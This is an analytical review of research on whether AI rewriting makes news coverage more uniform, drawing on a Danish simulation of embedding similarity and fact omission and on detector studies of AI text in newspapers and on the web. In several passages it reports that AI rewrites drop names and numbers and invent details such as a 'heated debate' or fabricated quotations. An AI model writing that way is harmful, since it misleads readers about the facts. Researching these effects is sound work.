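The −0.005 is the most damaging figure for the gravity well. If GPT-4o drew its articles towards a common region, rewrites of different articles should be more alike than the human articles were. They were less alike. The same was true for Llama and DeepSeek, in both environments, whenever the AI share was at least 25 per cent. (At 10 per cent, there were too few such pairs to matter.)

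### Which way do the rewrites move?

The fixed-distance account does not specify which direction rewriting moves an article, and we need to know that to judge whether there is any pull. Johansen and Baumann measure direction with a "source-relative shift", which is a rewrite's average similarity to the rest of the coverage minus its source's average similarity to the same articles. A positive shift means that rewriting moved the article towards the other coverage.

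For single-source rewrites, the shift is negative in both environments, and the averages for GPT-4o suggest it is about −0.04 in each. The fourth version predicts this for the homogeneous environment, where the well is supposed to lie beside the cluster. In the heterogeneous environment, the well is supposed to lie within human coverage, so a rewrite should end up closer to the other articles than its source was, but it ends up further away.

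#### A shared change of direction

GPT-4o evidently changes a given article in much the same way each time. Two of its rewrites of the same article had an average similarity of 0.930, even though they were written for different outlets. If each rewrite had kept most of its source's direction in embedding space and added something unrelated, the similarity would have been about 0.914 × 0.914 = 0.835. This is because unrelated additions are almost at right angles in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so they add almost nothing to the similarity.

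Rewrites of different articles also seem to share some feature that human articles lack, which may be the model's style. GPT-4o's rewrites were about 95 per cent as similar to the rest of the coverage as human articles were (0.731 against 0.769). If rewrites of different articles shared only what they have in common with human coverage, their similarity to each other would be about 0.95² × 0.769, or 0.695. Judging by the number of articles per topic, perhaps a tenth to a sixth of the AI–AI pairs were rewrites of the same article. Removing these from the AI–AI average leaves an estimated 0.73 to 0.75 for rewrites of different articles, which is higher than 0.695.

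When models revised student essays in a study by Abdulhai and colleagues, the essays also moved in a common direction, furthest with GPT-5 mini and least with Claude Haiku. But texts can move in the same direction without getting closer together, so this shift does not by itself show a gravity well.

#### Losing what is distinctive

The best evidence for a genuine pull is that the rewrites lose more of what set the source article apart than of what it shared with other coverage. In the homogeneous environment, a human article has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.769 to other human articles, a gap of 0.231. Its GPT-4o rewrite has a similarity of 0.914 to the source and 0.731 to the other articles, a gap of 0.183. By this measure, the rewrite keeps about 79 per cent of what was distinctive and 95 per cent of what was shared. For DeepSeek, the figures are 71 and 94 per cent. These estimates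 are approximate because the averages cover slightly different mixtures of topics, but the pattern holds for all three models in both environments.

That loss alone would draw rewrites closer together. This does not happen in the single-source data because the models also add differences that more than offset the loss.

*Learn-to-Distance* (2026), which develops a method for detecting machine-written text, uses a geometric picture that fits these results better than a well does. It assumes that a model's output is a projection of human text onto a smaller subspace. Rewrites could then lose certain kinds of variation, as a shadow loses an object's height, and still differ from one another in subject and meaning. From this assumption, *Learn-to-Distance* proves that human text moves further on average than machine-written text when a model rewrites it, because machine-written text has already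 lost the features that the projection removes.

The projection is an assumption, not a measurement of news. *Learn-to-Distance* shows that it also varies with the prompt, even for the same model. A newsroom that asks for a "polished" version may therefore get a different shift from one that asks for a new version.

#### Two sources and the average

Averaging explains well why a merged article ends up closer to the rest of the coverage than its sources when the sources are very different, and further away when they are almost identical. Suppose both sources have a similarity of 0.769 to a third article. If their similarity to each other is 0.95, their average is only about 0.01 more similar to the third article than either source is. If it is 0.60, the average is about 0.09 more similar. Rewriting tends to move an article away from the rest of the coverage. The gain from averaging is too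 small to offset this when the sources are almost identical, but can outweigh it when they are very different.

A gravity well inside the coverage would produce a similar pattern, because sources that are far from each other also tend to be far from the centre and would move further towards it. But a well isn't needed to explain that pattern, or to explain why merged articles cluster. If human articles have an average similarity of 0.769, averaging each of two separate pairs gives results with a similarity of about 0.869. GPT-4o's merged articles had a similarity of only 0.830, even including those that shared a source, so they were less alike than simple averaging would have made them.

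Averaging does not fully explain the results for the merged articles. An average of two sources would have had a similarity of about 0.818 to the other human articles, but GPT-4o's merged articles had a similarity of 0.735. As with single-source rewriting, the model moved the text away from human coverage.

#### When there is no source

Having a source article may keep news rewrites from falling into a gravity well. When Abdulhai and colleagues had models write essays from scratch, the essays clustered tightly in a region with no human essays, which closely matches the original gravity well metaphor. The metaphors about time in the *Artificial Hivemind* study also formed two main clusters, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the study has no human answers for comparison.

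The gravity well could therefore better describe a newsroom that asks a chatbot for "an article about the strike" than one that gives it a report to rewrite, which is the only case the Danish simulation tested.

### What happens as the AI share grows?

A crossover, where similarity falls at first and then rises, would not prove that there is a well. Similarity would eventually rise even without any pull, because the human sources run out. The March version inferred a "tipping point" between AI shares of 25 and 50 per cent from its regression results.

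The table describes a hypothetical event with twelve articles as GPT-4o's single-source rewrites replace more and more of them. It uses the averages from the homogeneous environment, including own-source pairs. It assumes that rewrites of different articles have a similarity of 0.74 and that the model rewrites only the remaining human reports.

| AI-written articles | Human reports left | Mean similarity |
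|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.769 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.761 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.766 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.797 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.927 |

As the share of AI rewrites grows, similarity dips slightly, returns almost to its starting point when half the articles are rewrites, and then climbs steeply because more articles have the same source. Rewrites of different articles never become more alike than the human articles were. A later study that found similarity rising at high shares of AI articles could therefore confirm the gravity well only if it separated rewrites of the same source from rewrites of different ones.

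The two accounts have different consequences for information diversity. If there were a strong well, AI-written articles would be much the same whatever reports they were based on. Sending more reporters to an event would add variety through their own articles, but the AI rewrites would lose most of it. Fixing this would require training or prompting the model in ways that reduce the pull.

If rewrites stay close to their sources, the number of independent reports matters most. Twelve outlets that rewrite six reports can still pass on much of what six reporters found, but if all twelve rewrite the same report, they have only one reporter's material to work with, however inventive the model. In that case, paying for more original reporting would do more for the public than switching to a model with a livelier style.

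The Danish data fit the second account better for single-source rewriting, although the models lose some of what makes each source distinctive. Mean similarity is therefore a poor warning sign when AI writes only a small share of the articles. In the example, replacing three of the twelve articles with AI-written ones removes a quarter of the independent reports but makes the coverage look slightly more varied.

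## Does greater distance between articles mean more information?

Greater distance between articles does not by itself mean more information. A rewrite that leaves out the names and numbers in its source moves away from that source in embedding space, so semantic diversity can rise while readers learn less. In Johansen and Baumann's Danish simulation, rewrites omitted 24 to 38 per cent of the named entities in their sources and 10 to 28 per cent of the numbers. The models added new names and numbers at lower rates.

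### A vaguer article can look more diverse

Suppose three newspapers print the same agency report about an invented town:

> Lindby Council voted 16 to 13 on Tuesday to close Skovvang School, saving 12 million kroner a year. Mayor Anna Holm said the number of pupils had fallen from 310 to 190. Peter Lund of the teachers' union called the decision a breach of promise.

The report contains four named entities and five numbers. The third newspaper then replaces it with a model's rewrite:

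> After a heated debate, local politicians have decided to close Skovvang School. They expect considerable savings at a time of falling pupil numbers, but teachers are deeply disappointed.

Three of the four names, all five numbers, and the union's accusation that the council broke a promise are gone. The "heated debate" has no basis in the source.

The third newspaper could instead keep the agency text and add one sentence from its own reporter, who has learned that buses to the nearest school will cost 8 million kroner a year. That is important news, because the cost cancels two thirds of the saving.

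The table assumes that the rewrite has a similarity of 0.90 to the agency report and the extended version 0.97.

| Third newspaper prints | Mean similarity | Distinct names and numbers across all three | Average per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency report | 1.00 | 9 | 9.0 |
| The rewrite | 0.93 | 9 | 6.3 |
| The report plus one new fact | 0.98 | 10 | 9.3 |

The rewrite adds the most diversity as measured by mean similarity, but it is the only option that leaves readers with less information. The similarities are invented, but their order is realistic because rewording every sentence usually changes an embedding more than adding one sentence to an otherwise identical article.

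### What the rewrites left out

For each rewrite, Johansen and Baumann's software listed the distinct people, organisations and places in the source and checked which appeared in the rewrite. It did the same for numbers. The omission rate is the share of the source's items missing from the rewrite, and the addition rate is the share of the rewrite's items missing from the source. The two rates have different denominators, so subtracting one from the other does not give a net loss.

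Strict matching probably inflates the omission rate for names. Names must be identical apart from capitalization, so shortening "Anna Holm" to "Holm" counts as losing one name and adding another. For numbers, matching errors can raise or lower the rate. The software recognizes only digits, so "12" counts as lost if the rewrite spells it out, but a 3 in a football score matches a 3 in a date. Sources without any numbers count as having no omissions, which lowers the average.

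Simple counts that do not depend on matching also show a loss. The rewrites had fewer named entities than human articles, by 0.33 to 0.49 standard deviations depending on the model, and fewer numbers, by 0.43 to 0.46. DeepSeek's articles contained fewer of both even though they were 0.75 standard deviations longer than human ones.

When a model merges two articles, the result can omit a larger share of the named entities than a single-source rewrite does and still contain more of them. The merged articles kept 78 to 83 per cent of the named entities that appeared in both sources, but only 42 to 47 per cent of those that appeared in one. Suppose two sources have ten names each and share five, making fifteen in total. At roughly these rates, the merged article keeps four of the shared names and four or five of the other ten. That gives it eight or nine names, though it omits over 40 per cent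 of the total. A single-source rewrite that omits 27 per cent of ten names keeps only about seven. In the Danish data, merged articles had about 0.24 standard deviations more named entities than single-source rewrites, though they were also longer.

A merged article mostly loses names that appeared in only one of its two sources. An editor would probably cut them too, because names in both reports tend to be central to the story. But if many outlets merge articles this way, the details that distinguish one newsroom's reporting from another's are the most likely to disappear.

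#### Compared with journalists

Journalists also cut material when they adapt a story, so some omission is normal. Johansen and Baumann compared how journalists and DeepSeek adapted the same 1,700 news agency articles. Journalists left out 11.8 per cent of the named entities, and DeepSeek left out 25.4 per cent.

The comparison is useful as a measure of what readers would lose if a newsroom switched from its current handling of agency copy to an AI rewrite. It does not show that journalists are twice as careful when they rewrite, because many outlets reprint agency copy almost word for word and so omit almost nothing. Strict matching also favours copying, since a copied name always matches.

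#### More diversity, more omission

The simulated conditions that raised semantic diversity more also tended to omit more. The rank correlations between the change in similarity and the omission rate were between −0.67 and −0.88. A value of −1 would mean that ranking the conditions by how far similarity fell gave the same order as ranking them by omission rate.

The correlation does not prove that omission caused the extra distance, because a model that rewrites more heavily probably both changes more words and drops more details. Raising the temperature seems to have this effect. At 1.2, where similarity fell furthest, the articles also had fewer names and numbers. DeepSeek omitted especially many facts when asked for an agency-style summary, and fewer when told to edit lightly or to preserve every source and figure. A newsroom can therefore keep more facts by changing its instructions,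 but light editing added almost no semantic diversity.

### What an embedding mixes together

Distance in embedding space reflects framing, style and length as well as facts. Vargas and colleagues tried to find out which of these distinguished human-written from machine-written text. They took abstracts of economics papers, had Llama 2 write counterparts, and found the direction in embedding space along which the texts varied most. Authorship by a person or the model accounted for 82 per cent of the variation along that direction. Length, measured as whether the abstract was shorter than 1,500 characters, accounted for 57 per cent, and the use of at least one of six words such as "innovation" or "insight" accounted for 54 per cent. These figures overlap because Llama's abstracts were longer and used such words more often.

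When models could write freely, a simple classifier using only the embeddings distinguished their text from human text with over 98 per cent accuracy. It could not do so reliably for translations of a sentence or less, which leave little room for style. A rewritten news article falls between these cases, since it follows a source but is hundreds of words long. Vargas and colleagues also used older models than the Danish study did, so the 98 per cent figure may not apply to that study.

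If one of ten newspapers starts using a model, its articles may differ from the others partly because they sound machine-written. Mean similarity would then fall, which would be interpreted as greater diversity. Readers might not notice the difference. When Johansen and Baumann showed Danes an AI-written and a human-written extract and asked which was AI-generated, wrong answers outnumbered right ones, and the most common mistake was choosing the human one.

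### Is cosine similarity itself arbitrary?

A more basic objection is that the angle between two embeddings may be an accident of training. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that this can happen in a simple kind of recommendation model. The model gives every user and film a list of numbers, and predicts a user's interest in a film by multiplying their two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

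Suppose film A is at (1, 1), film B is at (1, −1) and a user is at (2, 1). The predictions are 3 for A and 1 for B, and the films have a cosine similarity of 0. Tripling the first number for every film and dividing the first number for every user by three moves the films to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user to (2/3, 1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the films' similarity is now 0.8. Doing the same to the second number instead makes the similarity −0.8.

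Under one common training objective, all these versions fit the data equally well. In a special case, Steck and colleagues found a permissible rescaling that gives every pair of different items a similarity of zero. Another common objective fixes the angles, but it is still unknown whether those angles reflect meaning as well as possible. The proofs cover only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep networks, the kind that embed news articles, but they did not test any. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the more general argument that many transformations of an embedding space preserve all its information but change the cosines.

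*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from how the model is trained. If training forces every embedding to have length 1, the model cannot rescale the films to (3, 1) and (3, −1), because both are longer than 1. Bouhsine concedes that shortening the embeddings after training does not help, because the arbitrary scaling has already changed their directions.

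The proof doesn't cover the case where a rise in one number exactly offsets a fall in another. For example, rescaling can move films at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) to (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50). Both lengths stay at 1, but the similarity rises from 0 to 0.5. With thousands of varied texts, one rescaling is very unlikely to preserve every length, so Bouhsine's conclusion should hold in practice.

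Bouhsine lists sentence-transformers among the models that avoid the problem. The main Danish embedding model belongs to this family, but developers train these models in different ways, so it may still have the problem. Even if training fixes the angle between two articles, that angle can still reflect style more than facts.

Some embedding models also give all texts a large shared component, which raises the cosine similarity between every pair. For example, texts at (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0, but adding a third coordinate of 3 to both raises it to 0.9. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check of whether a particular model's geometry makes cosine similarity reliable.

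The Danish study is partly protected from these problems because it mainly compares averages from the same embedding model on the same topics. An arbitrary scale could easily change the size of the difference between two averages, but is less likely to reverse its direction in all the single-source conditions and with several embedding models.

### How the claim of narrower variance changed

One of the study's main findings changed between versions. In the fourth version, the dispersion of similarity was lower for AI-written articles than for human ones with all three models, by 0.020 for GPT-4o and Llama and 0.030 for DeepSeek. Johansen and Baumann called this "variance compression". In the November version, the effect was consistent only for multi-source rewriting.

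The fourth version's regression was already a reason for caution about its headline figures, which applied to single-source rewriting in the homogeneous environment at an AI share of 10 per cent. When the regression's adjustments for the heterogeneous environment and a 50 per cent share are applied, the gaps shrink to about 0.004 for GPT-4o, 0.002 for Llama and 0.013 for DeepSeek. For the original setting, a topic-by-topic comparison in the November version gives gaps of only 0.003, 0.001 and 0.011 for the same models.

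A likely reason for the change is that the new embeddings cover more of each article. The fourth version's supplement argued that most articles fitted within the embedding model's limit, but it gave that limit as 512 tokens instead of 128. In the homogeneous environment, 83,886 different texts are longer than 128 tokens, so the old embeddings probably left out much of their content. A rewrite may differ from its source more in the opening than in the rest of the text. If so, including the rest, as the November version does, would make the source stand out more as the rewrite's closest match and so increase the rewrite's dispersion.

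However, Johansen and Baumann do not say why the finding changed, and they altered other parts of the analysis too. The fourth version's figures adjust for length, names, numbers and tone, all of which rewriting affects. The November version also reports results without these adjustments, and its topic-by-topic comparison keeps topics with many articles from dominating the result. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to rerun the old analysis with only the embeddings changed.

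The choice of embedding model also affects the results for dispersion. When Johansen and Baumann compared a mixture of language models with each model alone, the mixture had more dispersion in more conditions with some embedding models than with others.

### How far the checks go

Two other embedding models, BGE-M3 and Qwen3-Embedding-4B, gave mostly the same results as the main model. Articles' mean similarities under the main model correlated at 0.94 with those under each of the other two. The change in similarity had the opposite sign in five of the 48 main conditions under BGE-M3 and in three under Qwen. All of these were multi-source conditions in which similarity had changed by less than 0.005 under the main model.

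The size of the effects is less certain. In one regression, GPT-4o's articles were less similar to the rest of the coverage than human articles were, by 0.022 with the main embedding model, 0.014 with BGE-M3 and 0.039 with Qwen. The checks support the direction of the single-source results, but they cannot show that distance represents information, because the three embedding models would also agree if they all responded strongly to machine style.

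Johansen and Baumann also compared their measure with readers' judgements. In June 2025, the polling company Epinion showed 1,201 Danes two short extracts on the same topic, one written by a journalist and one by GPT-4o, and asked them to rate the extracts' similarity from 0 to 10. Pairs with higher cosine similarity got higher average ratings. The correlation stayed between 0.87 and 0.97 whichever single pair Johansen and Baumann left out.

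However, there were only five pairs, and each person saw one of them. The large number of respondents makes each pair's average rating precise, but it doesn't make up for the small number of pairs. Johansen and Baumann chose pairs with similarities from 0.38 to 0.88. That range is much wider than the gap between the averages of their two environments, and a wide range makes a correlation easier to find. The embeddings also covered whole articles, while respondents read only the first 133 words of each.

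The predicted rating also rose by only about 1.7 points out of 10 from the lowest similarity in the survey to the highest. If the same linear relationship held for small changes, the average fall of 0.018 that GPT-4o produced in the homogeneous environment would correspond to about 0.06 of a point. Readers would be unlikely to notice a difference that small, although individual pairs can change much more than the average.

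Johansen and Baumann describe their survey as a limited check. It cannot show whether facts, framing or style influenced the ratings, and it measured how similar readers found the texts rather than what they learned from them. A better test would be to ask people factual questions after they had read either the source or the rewrite.

### Counting claims, sources and viewpoints

A more direct measure would split each article into factual claims and match those that mean the same. Researchers could then count how many distinct claims all the articles on an event contain, how many the average article contains, and how many appear in only one outlet. In the Lindby example, the rewrite would lower the average and add nothing to the total except the unfounded "heated debate", while the sentence about buses would raise both. Researchers could also use these counts to tell whether an omission matters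 to the public as a whole. People can still find the mayor's name if a rewrite drops it but another newspaper prints it, whereas a fact is lost if the rewrite omits it and replaces the only article that contained it.

Doing this for a year of news would probably require a language model to extract and match the claims, with people checking a sample, as Kim and colleagues did for arguments in opinion essays. The model would have to identify "Holm" and "the mayor" as the same person, which the Danish software could not do.

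To count sources, researchers would list the people and documents each article quotes or cites. This is stricter than counting names, because an article can name the union's representative without reporting anything he said. Researchers could also record whether each quoted person is a politician, an expert or someone affected by the decision. Ten articles that all quote the same mayor would then score as less varied than ten that also quote parents and teachers, even if the wording varied equally in both sets.

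The Danish study's check on political blocs is a simple starting point for measuring viewpoints. When a single source named politicians from both the red and the blue bloc, the rewrite still named both in 93 per cent of 4,951 cases. When a model merged two articles, at least one of which named both blocs, the result named both in 86 per cent of 6,373 cases. The rewrites did not consistently favour one side. When only one bloc remained, it was more often the red bloc in these two groups, but more often the blue bloc in the smaller group of articles merged from a red-only and a blue-only source. A fuller measure would record each politician's position and the reasons the article gave for it.

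A model's fabrications can inflate all of these counts. An invented heated debate would count as a distinct claim, and a made-up quotation would count as a source. Researchers should therefore count only claims and quotations they can trace to the original reporting or confirm independently.

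## Has published news already become more uniform?

No one seems to have measured whether different newspapers' articles on the same events have become more alike since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers have measured how much published text is AI-generated, and whether vocabulary and style have changed. About one in eleven articles that American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025 was at least partly AI-generated, and words typical of AI-generated text have become more common in news in most of the languages studied. The evidence that articles have become more alike is much weaker.

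### How much of the news is machine-written?

For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. They ran each article through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how likely a text is to be AI-written. Pangram labelled 5.2 per cent of the articles AI-generated and another 3.9 per cent mixed, meaning some passages looked machine-written and others human. In a mixed article, the model may have written a first draft or only polished the reporter's.

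Use was very uneven. Pangram flagged 1.7 per cent of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000, and 9.3 per cent at smaller ones. It flagged 31 per cent of articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish. Rates were high for weather, technology and health, and low for crime, religion and war. Among owners, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, which own chains of local papers, had rates above 15 per cent, while Hearst's was below 1 per cent. A town whose only newspaper has an owner that uses AI heavily may therefore get a much higher share of AI-written news than the national figure.

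At the biggest newspapers, the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*, Pangram flagged AI text in 4.6 per cent of opinion pieces but only 0.7 per cent of other articles. Most of the writers whose work was flagged were occasional contributors, not staff.

Readers can rarely tell when a newspaper article was written with AI. Of 200 articles that Russell and colleagues flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, only seven disclosed it. Of those newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed its use and two banned it. The researchers also fact-checked a sample of articles, and found false or invented claims in 41 of 100 AI-generated articles and five of 100 human-written ones.

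#### Could the detector be wrong?

With so little disclosure, these estimates depend on the detector, Pangram, and some of Russell's co-authors work at the company that sells it. The researchers therefore compared Pangram with a competitor, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles. GPTZero gave the same label to 490 of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human-written, but to only 392 of the 500 it had labelled AI-generated. If those rates held for the whole collection, and leaving aside the mixed articles, GPTZero would flag about 5.9 per cent of it, compared with Pangram's 5.2, though the two programs would label many individual articles differently.

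As another check, Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when almost no one could have used ChatGPT. It flagged five, or 0.1 per cent. False alarms at that rate would explain very little of the 9.1 per cent. But routine reports in small papers might trigger more false alarms than polished essays do. Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Echoes of Automation* that some flagged texts from radio stations and broadcasters looked like templates, such as weather forecasts, and may not have come from language models. Weather makes up less than 1 per cent of the newspaper articles, though, so weather templates cannot account for much of the 9.1 per cent.

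Machine translation probably doesn't explain the high rate in other languages. When Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages, the translations usually got lower AI scores than the originals.

Ansari and colleagues also studied change over time in more than 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024, counting an article as AI-generated only if at least two of three detectors flagged it. In local outlets' opinion sections, the share of articles counted as AI-generated grew about tenfold after ChatGPT's release. That multiple is unreliable because the few articles flagged before the release were probably mostly false alarms. With half as many false alarms, the rise to the same later share would have been about twentyfold.

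### How much of it do people read?

AI text is more common on the web as a whole than in newspapers. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24 per cent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They used 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the web.

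Their estimate corrects for the detectors' mistakes. Suppose a share p of pages contains AI text, and a detector catches a share s of those pages but also wrongly flags a share f of the others. Then

flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

and solving for p gives

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

If a detector flags 12 per cent of pages, catches 80 per cent of AI text and wrongly flags 2 per cent of human text, the true share of AI text is (0.12 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 12.8 per cent. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with two detectors whose error rates could differ between languages. They estimated the rate of false alarms from pages archived before 2022, and the rate of missed cases from texts of known origin.

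The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) reports that the Pew Research Center, also using Common Crawl, found strong signs of AI authorship in about 10 per cent of English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues put the share of English-language pages at 33 per cent. Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. Pew looked for signs that a model had written or heavily edited a page, while Visokay and colleagues included edited pages more broadly and allowed for AI-written or edited pages that the detectors missed.

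Estimates of AI use also depend on whether a study counts all pages or only new ones. Pew Research Center found signs of AI in more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. That figure is the fairer comparison for newspapers because news is mostly new text, although only 10 to 15 per cent of pages in Pew's samples carried a publication date.

#### Well-connected and poorly connected sites

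Visokay and colleagues also ranked sites by PageRank, a score that is high for sites with links from many other well-linked sites. The two lowest of their six tiers contain 99 per cent of sites, including those of hair salons, dog walkers and local clubs. These tiers produced 78.8 per cent of the growth in AI text since December 2021, slightly more than their 70.5 per cent share of pages. The tiers differ more clearly in their rate of AI text, which was 27.5 per cent of pages in the lowest tier and 11.6 per cent in the highest.

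PageRank can also be read as the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend on each site. A rough calculation that weights the tiers by PageRank suggests that between 16 and 21 per cent of the pages this person sees would contain AI text, instead of 24 per cent.

Real readers don't click at random, and none of these figures measures news separately. National news outlets share the middle tiers with universities and government bodies. The newspaper audit is a better guide, and it also found the least AI text in the newspapers with the most readers. So the typical news article an American reads is probably less likely to be AI-written than the typical article published. The likely exceptions are people who depend on a small local paper or on Spanish-language news. The circulation figures behind this comparison mostly date from 2019 and count only printed copies, but large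 newspapers presumably still have far more online readers than small ones.

### Are AI-written pages more alike?

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, tested whether the web becomes more uniform as AI text spreads. They sampled English-language pages that the Internet Archive first saved in each of 33 months from August 2022 to May 2025, taking at most one page per site. By mid-2025, the AI-text detector Pangram classed about 35 per cent of these new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

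For each month, the researchers calculated the average cosine similarity between pages and an overall score for the amount of AI text. Months with more AI text tended to have more similar pages, with a correlation of 0.47. If the two were unrelated, a correlation this strong would arise by chance in about 0.4 per cent of cases. AI pages were also 33 per cent more similar to one another than other pages were, with average similarities of 0.0701 and 0.0526.

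Both averages are close to zero because random web pages are mostly about unrelated things. The web as a whole cannot have become 33 per cent more uniform, since most new pages were still human-written. At a 35 per cent AI share, average similarity would rise by about 4 per cent if an AI page and a human page are as alike as two human pages. If their similarity is halfway between the two averages, the rise would be about 12 per cent. Average similarity could fall if AI pages are unlike human ones, as the rewrites in the Danish simulation were.

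The monthly correlation does not show that AI caused the rise. AI text increased through almost the whole period, so it would correlate with anything else that rose over the same months. If more shops and marketing firms set up websites each year, for example, pages would become more alike whoever wrote them. Neighbouring months also tend to resemble each other, so 33 months provide less information than 33 independent observations would, and the 0.4 per cent figure is too low.

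The 33 per cent difference has a similar weakness. People who publish AI text may write about a narrower range of subjects, such as product reviews and health tips. Dolezal and colleagues didn't compare pages on the same subject, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from who chooses to use them.

#### Why the test for style found less

In a survey for the same study, 83 per cent of American adults agreed that individual writing styles are disappearing as AI text spreads. The data didn't confirm this. The correlation between AI text and similarity of style was 0.24, which could easily be due to chance.

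However, the measure of style was crude. Dolezal and colleagues listed every sequence of three characters in the first 2,000 characters of each page, then divided the number of sequences two pages share by the number that appear in either. For example, "news" contains *new* and *ews*, while "newer" contains *new*, *ewe* and *wer*. They share one sequence out of four, so their similarity is 0.25. Nearly all long English texts contain sequences such as *the* and *ing*, and many of the others depend on the page's subject. The measure also ignores how often each sequence occurs, and a page's tone hardly affects it.

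A more sensitive test, such as the style embeddings that *emb-diversity* used on essays, might give a different result. The two web results are also closer than "confirmed" for meaning and "not confirmed" for style suggest. With 33 months of data, the correlation of 0.24 for style has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.54, which includes the 0.47 found for meaning. The study therefore gives some evidence that pages have become more similar in meaning, but does not settle whether they have become more similar in style.

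### The spread of words that models favour

The vocabulary of news has changed. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, first identified the words a model overuses in each language. He gave GPT-4.1-mini the first half of up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021, had it write the rest, and compared its words with those in the real second halves. In English, a form of the verb "emphasize" appeared near the start of 5,180 of the model's continuations but only 16 of the human ones. Verbs with this meaning were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

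He then took the 20 most overused words in each language and counted them in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, they became 15.1 per cent more common on average, while words that the model uses about as often as people do became 4.5 per cent less common. The overused words became more common in 26 languages, by 25.5 per cent in English and 70.8 per cent in German. They became less common in the other eight, by almost a third in Persian.

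Changes in the corpus may explain some of this, because its mix of websites varies from year to year. Juzek could not correct for that, since the sentences are in random order and don't name the outlet. The comparison words partly address the problem, because a change of websites would not obviously favour the model's preferred words over them in so many languages. Some of the preferred words were already becoming slightly more common before ChatGPT.

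Even if AI caused the increase, newsrooms may not have used it. Journalists may pick up words they read elsewhere, and they quote people who use AI. Russell and colleagues found an article that Pangram classed as human-written but that contained an apparently AI-generated quotation.

A few extra words typical of language models hardly affect how similar two articles are. *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) compared about 30,000 English-language news articles from 2018 with a similar number from 2024. Words typical of language models rose from 0.230 to 0.347 per cent of all words, excluding common ones such as "the". That is about one extra word in 850, or roughly one for every three articles.

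They found no fall in vocabulary variety. Two of their three measures barely changed, and the third rose. But these measures only concern variety within a single article. If ten newspapers printed the same report, and it used a varied vocabulary, each copy would score well even though readers had only one report.

### Has style in the news become less varied?

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, came closest to a before-and-after measurement of variety between news articles. They measured five aspects of complexity, such as the number of different words and the distance between grammatically linked words, in each of 379,583 articles, then calculated how much the articles varied each month. The articles were published between January 2018 and November 2023 by Patch, a network of American local news sites with thousands of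 contributors.

This variation had been increasing slightly until ChatGPT came out, when it dropped sharply. It then continued to fall slowly. The timing is consistent with an effect of AI, but few contributors can have started using ChatGPT within weeks, so a change in what Patch published might better explain the sharp drop.

Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the share of AI-written articles in earlier months helped to predict changes in variation. It did for stories on Reddit and for scientific abstracts, but not for Patch. They suggest that editorial standards may protect news from AI's influence, which is hard to reconcile with their description of Patch as less regulated than larger outlets. The test may instead have been too weak, because it used about 50 usable months to estimate about 40 coefficients, one for each of the previous 20 months of both AI use and variation.

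*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* found stability in the *New York Times*. But Pangram flagged only 1.8 per cent of the *Times*'s news articles, so we would expect this stability whether or not AI makes writing more uniform.

Ansari and colleagues found a hint that AI could make different kinds of outlet sound more alike. Human-written paragraphs from local and major outlets differed by almost 12 points on a vocabulary index, while AI-generated ones differed by only 2. But they used only about 600 paragraphs, chosen because GPTZero classified them as human or AI with the highest confidence. This probably selected the most typical machine prose and so exaggerated its uniformity. An average for each group of outlets also cannot show whether two local papers have become more alike.

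### What a proper test would need

None of the existing collections can easily answer the main question. The sentences in Juzek's corpus are shuffled, so no one can put the articles back together. The Internet Archive study has one page per site, and the newspaper audit covers a single summer. A proper test would follow the same outlets from several years before ChatGPT until now, group their articles by event, and track mean within-topic similarity, as Johansen and Baumann did for a single year. It would have to use the same embedding model throughout, because changing the model would change the scores.

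A simple before-and-after comparison would still mislead, because similarity also depends on the news. An election or a pandemic gives every outlet the same material, and online papers were already relying heavily on agency copy before AI. Researchers could allow for this by comparing outlets that adopted AI with outlets that did not:

effect of AI = change in similarity between adopters − change in similarity between non-adopters

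If similarity rose from 0.74 to 0.77 among adopters and from 0.73 to 0.75 among non-adopters, the estimated effect would be the difference between the two increases, 0.01. This estimate is valid only if similarity would have changed by the same amount in both groups without adoption. Data from the years before ChatGPT could help check that assumption.

Papers in one chain often share articles and probably also a policy on AI, so the comparison should use only pairs of papers with different owners. A paper that cuts staff to save money may also adopt AI and print more agency copy at the same time, and any similarity caused by the agency copy would then look like an effect of AI. Researchers would need to record how many reporters each paper has and how much agency text it prints.

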